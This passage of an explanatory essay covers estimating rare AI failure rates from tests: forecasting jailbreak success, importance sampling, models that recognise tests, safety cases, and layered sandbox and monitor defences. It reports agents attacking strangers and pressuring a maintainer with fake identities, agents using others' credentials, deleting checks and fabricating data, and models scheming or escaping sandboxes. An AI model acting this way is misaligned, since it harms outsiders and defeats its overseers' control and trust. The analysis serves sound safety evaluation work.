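(The paper prints the formula for ψ(n) with a minus sign before b, which seems to be a slip.)

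It follows that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies that factor again at every further step:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
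|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 340 |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making it. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two versions of Claude from 2024 and the base models Anthropic had built them from.

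The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This is an advantage because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a typical factor of 3,000 or more. A developer who gets one forecast can't tell whether it is one of these large misses.

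The method also works for behaviour that no attacker is trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions companies use to adapt a model to a job. They then gave Claude multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. When no system prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict how it acts when it has real tools.

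An attacker doesn't need a prompt that works reliably. If a model answers n prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 prompts each elicit dangerous behaviour once in 100,000 attempts, trying each prompt once gives a 63 per cent chance of seeing that behaviour at least once. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall chance for up to 500,000 prompts. Their forecasts from samples of 1,000 were off by a factor of 20 on average.

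The forecasts depend on the line staying straight. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes. The method assumes the Gumbel shape, which produces the straight line. A thousand prompts can't show whether the line stays straight out to a billion, and Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments no more than about a thousand times as large as the sample. They think it could extend to billions of prompts, and they may be right, but Butler and Finelli's 23 bugs show how hard it is to check such trends in the range that matters. The forecasts also assume that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

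### Sampling where failures are likely

Testers who know roughly where the failures are can sample there more heavily and correct for it afterwards, a technique called *importance sampling*. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is about explosives, and the model fails on 1 per cent of these and never on anything else. Its overall failure rate is one in a million, so testers would expect about three failures in three million ordinary prompts. They would expect about 30 in just 3,000 questions about explosives. Multiplying the failure rate on those questions by 1/10,000 then estimates the overall rate, with a standard error of about 18 per cent of its value.

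In general, if q(x) is the probability of a prompt in real use and g(x) is its probability in the test, each failure gets the weight q(x)/g(x). The weighted average then estimates the failure rate in real use, as long as the test could draw any prompt on which the model might fail. In the example, the testers drew only questions about explosives, so they would have learned nothing about failures on other topics. Testers also need to know q(x), which a developer can estimate from its records but an outside auditor usually can't. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the technique to answers, where knowing what a harmful answer looks like would let testers estimate its probability with less computation.

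Developers can also bring the test closer to real use. According to *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, Head Topics' Japanese summary of OpenAI's methods, the company takes anonymised real conversations and simulates how different models would have behaved in them. The distribution of prompts is then close to that of real use, although people may ask a new model for different things once they find out what it can do.

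### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found dangerous behaviour it had not been looking for while comparing two *cyber ranges*. These are simulated computer networks in which an agent must solve a security problem, such as finding a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. In 10 of these runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking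 during testing* (2026) describes it as one of a growing number of similar disclosures.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which must therefore account for the other nine runs. These are the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson intervals:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Interval for the rate |
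|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 4% to 15% |

The intervals assume independent runs, but these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. If most of the nine Mythos runs resulted from one agent's initiative, they provide much less information than nine separate events would. This dependence also weakens the comparison between the two named models. If the runs were independent, a gap this large with Mythos doing worse would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, but shared files could easily produce it.

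Even if the runs were independent, 4 to 15 per cent would not be the rate at which these models attack people in ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block dangerous requests. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. It also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

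Reweighting can't turn the AISI figure into a deployment rate, because nobody measured what the same agents do with the filters on. A follow-up could vary internet access, filters and prompt quality separately, but 122 runs split across the eight combinations would leave about 15 for each. Even if none of those 15 runs failed, the true failure rate could still be 18 per cent. The ten runs do show that current agents can deceive and attack strangers without anyone asking them to, though one well-documented run would have been enough to show this.

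### Situations that a test leaves out

A larger sample narrows the interval only for the distribution that the tester is sampling. Suppose a model behaves badly only when a prompt contains an unusual feature, such as a particular company's name, and one test prompt in a billion has it. Three million tests would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a prompt. If the feature occurs in one real prompt in 1,000, a model with a billion daily uses would meet it a million times a day. The general bound for a change of distribution, given earlier for certificates, multiplies the tested bound of one in a million by a million. The resulting bound is 100 per cent, which places no limit on the failure rate.

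Jones and colleagues' extrapolation would not help either. It uses the ten highest scores in the sample, and if the feature makes no difference until it is present, those scores contain no information about it.

This can happen without a planted trigger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests from those failures. More draws from the old tests would probably not have revealed them, since a model that works for longer has more opportunities to take an unwanted action. Head Topics mentions another internal case, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notices too and disabled a security alert, a combination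 that few people would have thought to test.

Rare failures appear quickly in real use. At a billion uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about every minute and a half, though someone still has to notice it. But these failures have real consequences, which is a reason to start with a small group of users and limited permissions.

### Models that recognise tests

Random sampling also fails if a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting signs of an artificial set-up, such as invented data, inconsistent tool replies, or an obstacle that seems designed as a test. Head Topics' Japanese report on the post, *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, describes a chart in which newer and stronger models show more awareness in every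 evaluation listed.

Suppose that a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the other tests, and in real use, it fails at a rate r. The tester then observes a failure rate of (1 − a)r, so after n clean tests the bound on r is

3/((1 − a)n).

If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the tester needs ten times as many to get the same bound. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough. The share it recognises is hard to measure, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

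In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, measured how often models took *covert actions*, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They then trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at noticing tests. In the most pessimistic reading, o3's rate outside tests would still be 13 per cent, and the model would now recognise 97 per cent of the tests. Nothing suggests that this explains the whole drop, but the two rates alone can't rule it out, and running more of the same tests would not help.

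Tests can also overstate dangerous behaviour. *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often "metagame", which roughly means they reason about how someone will judge them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised OpenAI. One possible reason is that a model treats an obstacle in an obviously artificial test as part of a puzzle. The same uncertainty applies to AISI's ten runs, because AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

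Testers therefore can't correct their failure rates by multiplying them by a safety factor, because they don't know the direction of the error. The tests are still useful for comparing models. In OpenAI's study, the models that did better in the tests generally did better in real use too. To check whether a model's recognising the test is affecting a result, testers can make the same task more and more realistic. If the failure rate hardly changes, recognition is a less likely explanation, but the check doesn't work if the model can still tell the most realistic version from real work.

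### Random sampling and deliberate search

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. In *red-teaming*, people or other models try to make a model misbehave, keep the prompts that come closest, and improve on them. OpenAI has AI agents do this. Head Topics lists some of what they found: a model that used someone else's credentials to finish a task, one that deleted checks standing in its way, and one that made up substitute data without telling the user. Such a search can quickly find a failure that random sampling would miss for years, but, as the summary notes, it does not show how often the failure happens in real use.

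| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No failure in n random tests | The rate is below about 3/n for prompts like those tested | Rarer failures and other kinds of prompt |
| Some failures in n random tests | The rate lies in a certain interval for prompts like those tested | The rate in other conditions |
| A search finds a failure | The failure is possible | How often it happens |
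| A search finds nothing | This search, with this much effort, found no failure | Anything the search could not reach or gave up on too early |

Jones and colleagues point out that a search can mislead by finding a failure too rare ever to matter, or by missing a common one because the search was in the wrong place. The last row shows the familiar problem of a lender who looks for a fairer model and doesn't find one.

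As with certificates, the rate matters for accidents among ordinary users, but not for attacks. Once a working prompt is public, thousands of people can copy it, however rare it was in last month's traffic. A developer worried about attackers should therefore give more weight to a determined search than to random tests.

Sampling can also make a search more efficient. Jones and colleagues imagined a red team that could spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or a few from a better, more expensive one. They used small samples from each model to forecast which option would produce the most dangerous prompt. The forecast was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. When the two options actually differed by a factor of more than 100, it was right 79 per cent of the time.

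### Safety cases

Test results alone aren't enough to decide whether to deploy a system. In aviation and nuclear power, companies combine them with other evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The claim applies only to that context, just as a certificate applies only to the distribution it specifies.

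On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning* (training in which a model gets rewards for successful actions). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only training, not the model's later use inside or outside the company.

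Sampled tests have a limited role in these guidelines. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds beyond which work stops. Much of the rest concerns evidence that doesn't depend on the model behaving well. According to The Indian Express, developers should:

- check the training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating
- attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, to find gaps
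- monitor agents live, with automatic pauses
- store transcripts so that nobody can alter them later.

The Chinese site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run.

By November OpenAI was putting some of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and reviews a model's safety before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

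OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is a sound use of sampled tests, because a bad result is a good reason to hold a model back even if nobody knows exactly how often the bad behaviour occurs in real use. A good result would have been a much weaker reason to release the model.

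Several layers of protection can, in principle, reduce the number of clean runs that the rule of three requires. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one run in 1,000, the sandbox fails to contain one attempt in 1,000, and the monitor misses one escape in 1,000. Undetected escapes then happen once in a billion runs. Showing this directly would take three billion clean runs, but bounding each of the three rates takes only about 3,000 clean trials.

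Multiplying the rates is valid only if each layer's rate holds for the cases that got past the previous layer. An agent clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses every agent that escapes, the rate of undetected escapes is one in a million, a thousand times higher than the product. Butler and Finelli objected to the same assumption in aircraft software, where engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. They argued that no experiment could establish this independence at the level of reliability required.

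Deliberate attacks measure the later layers better than waiting for accidents does. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its training systems, which produces thousands of attempts where ordinary runs might produce a handful. A developer can then run the monitor on the attempts that get furthest. The resulting rates apply only to the attackers that took part, so the developer has to measure them again whenever it trains a more capable model.
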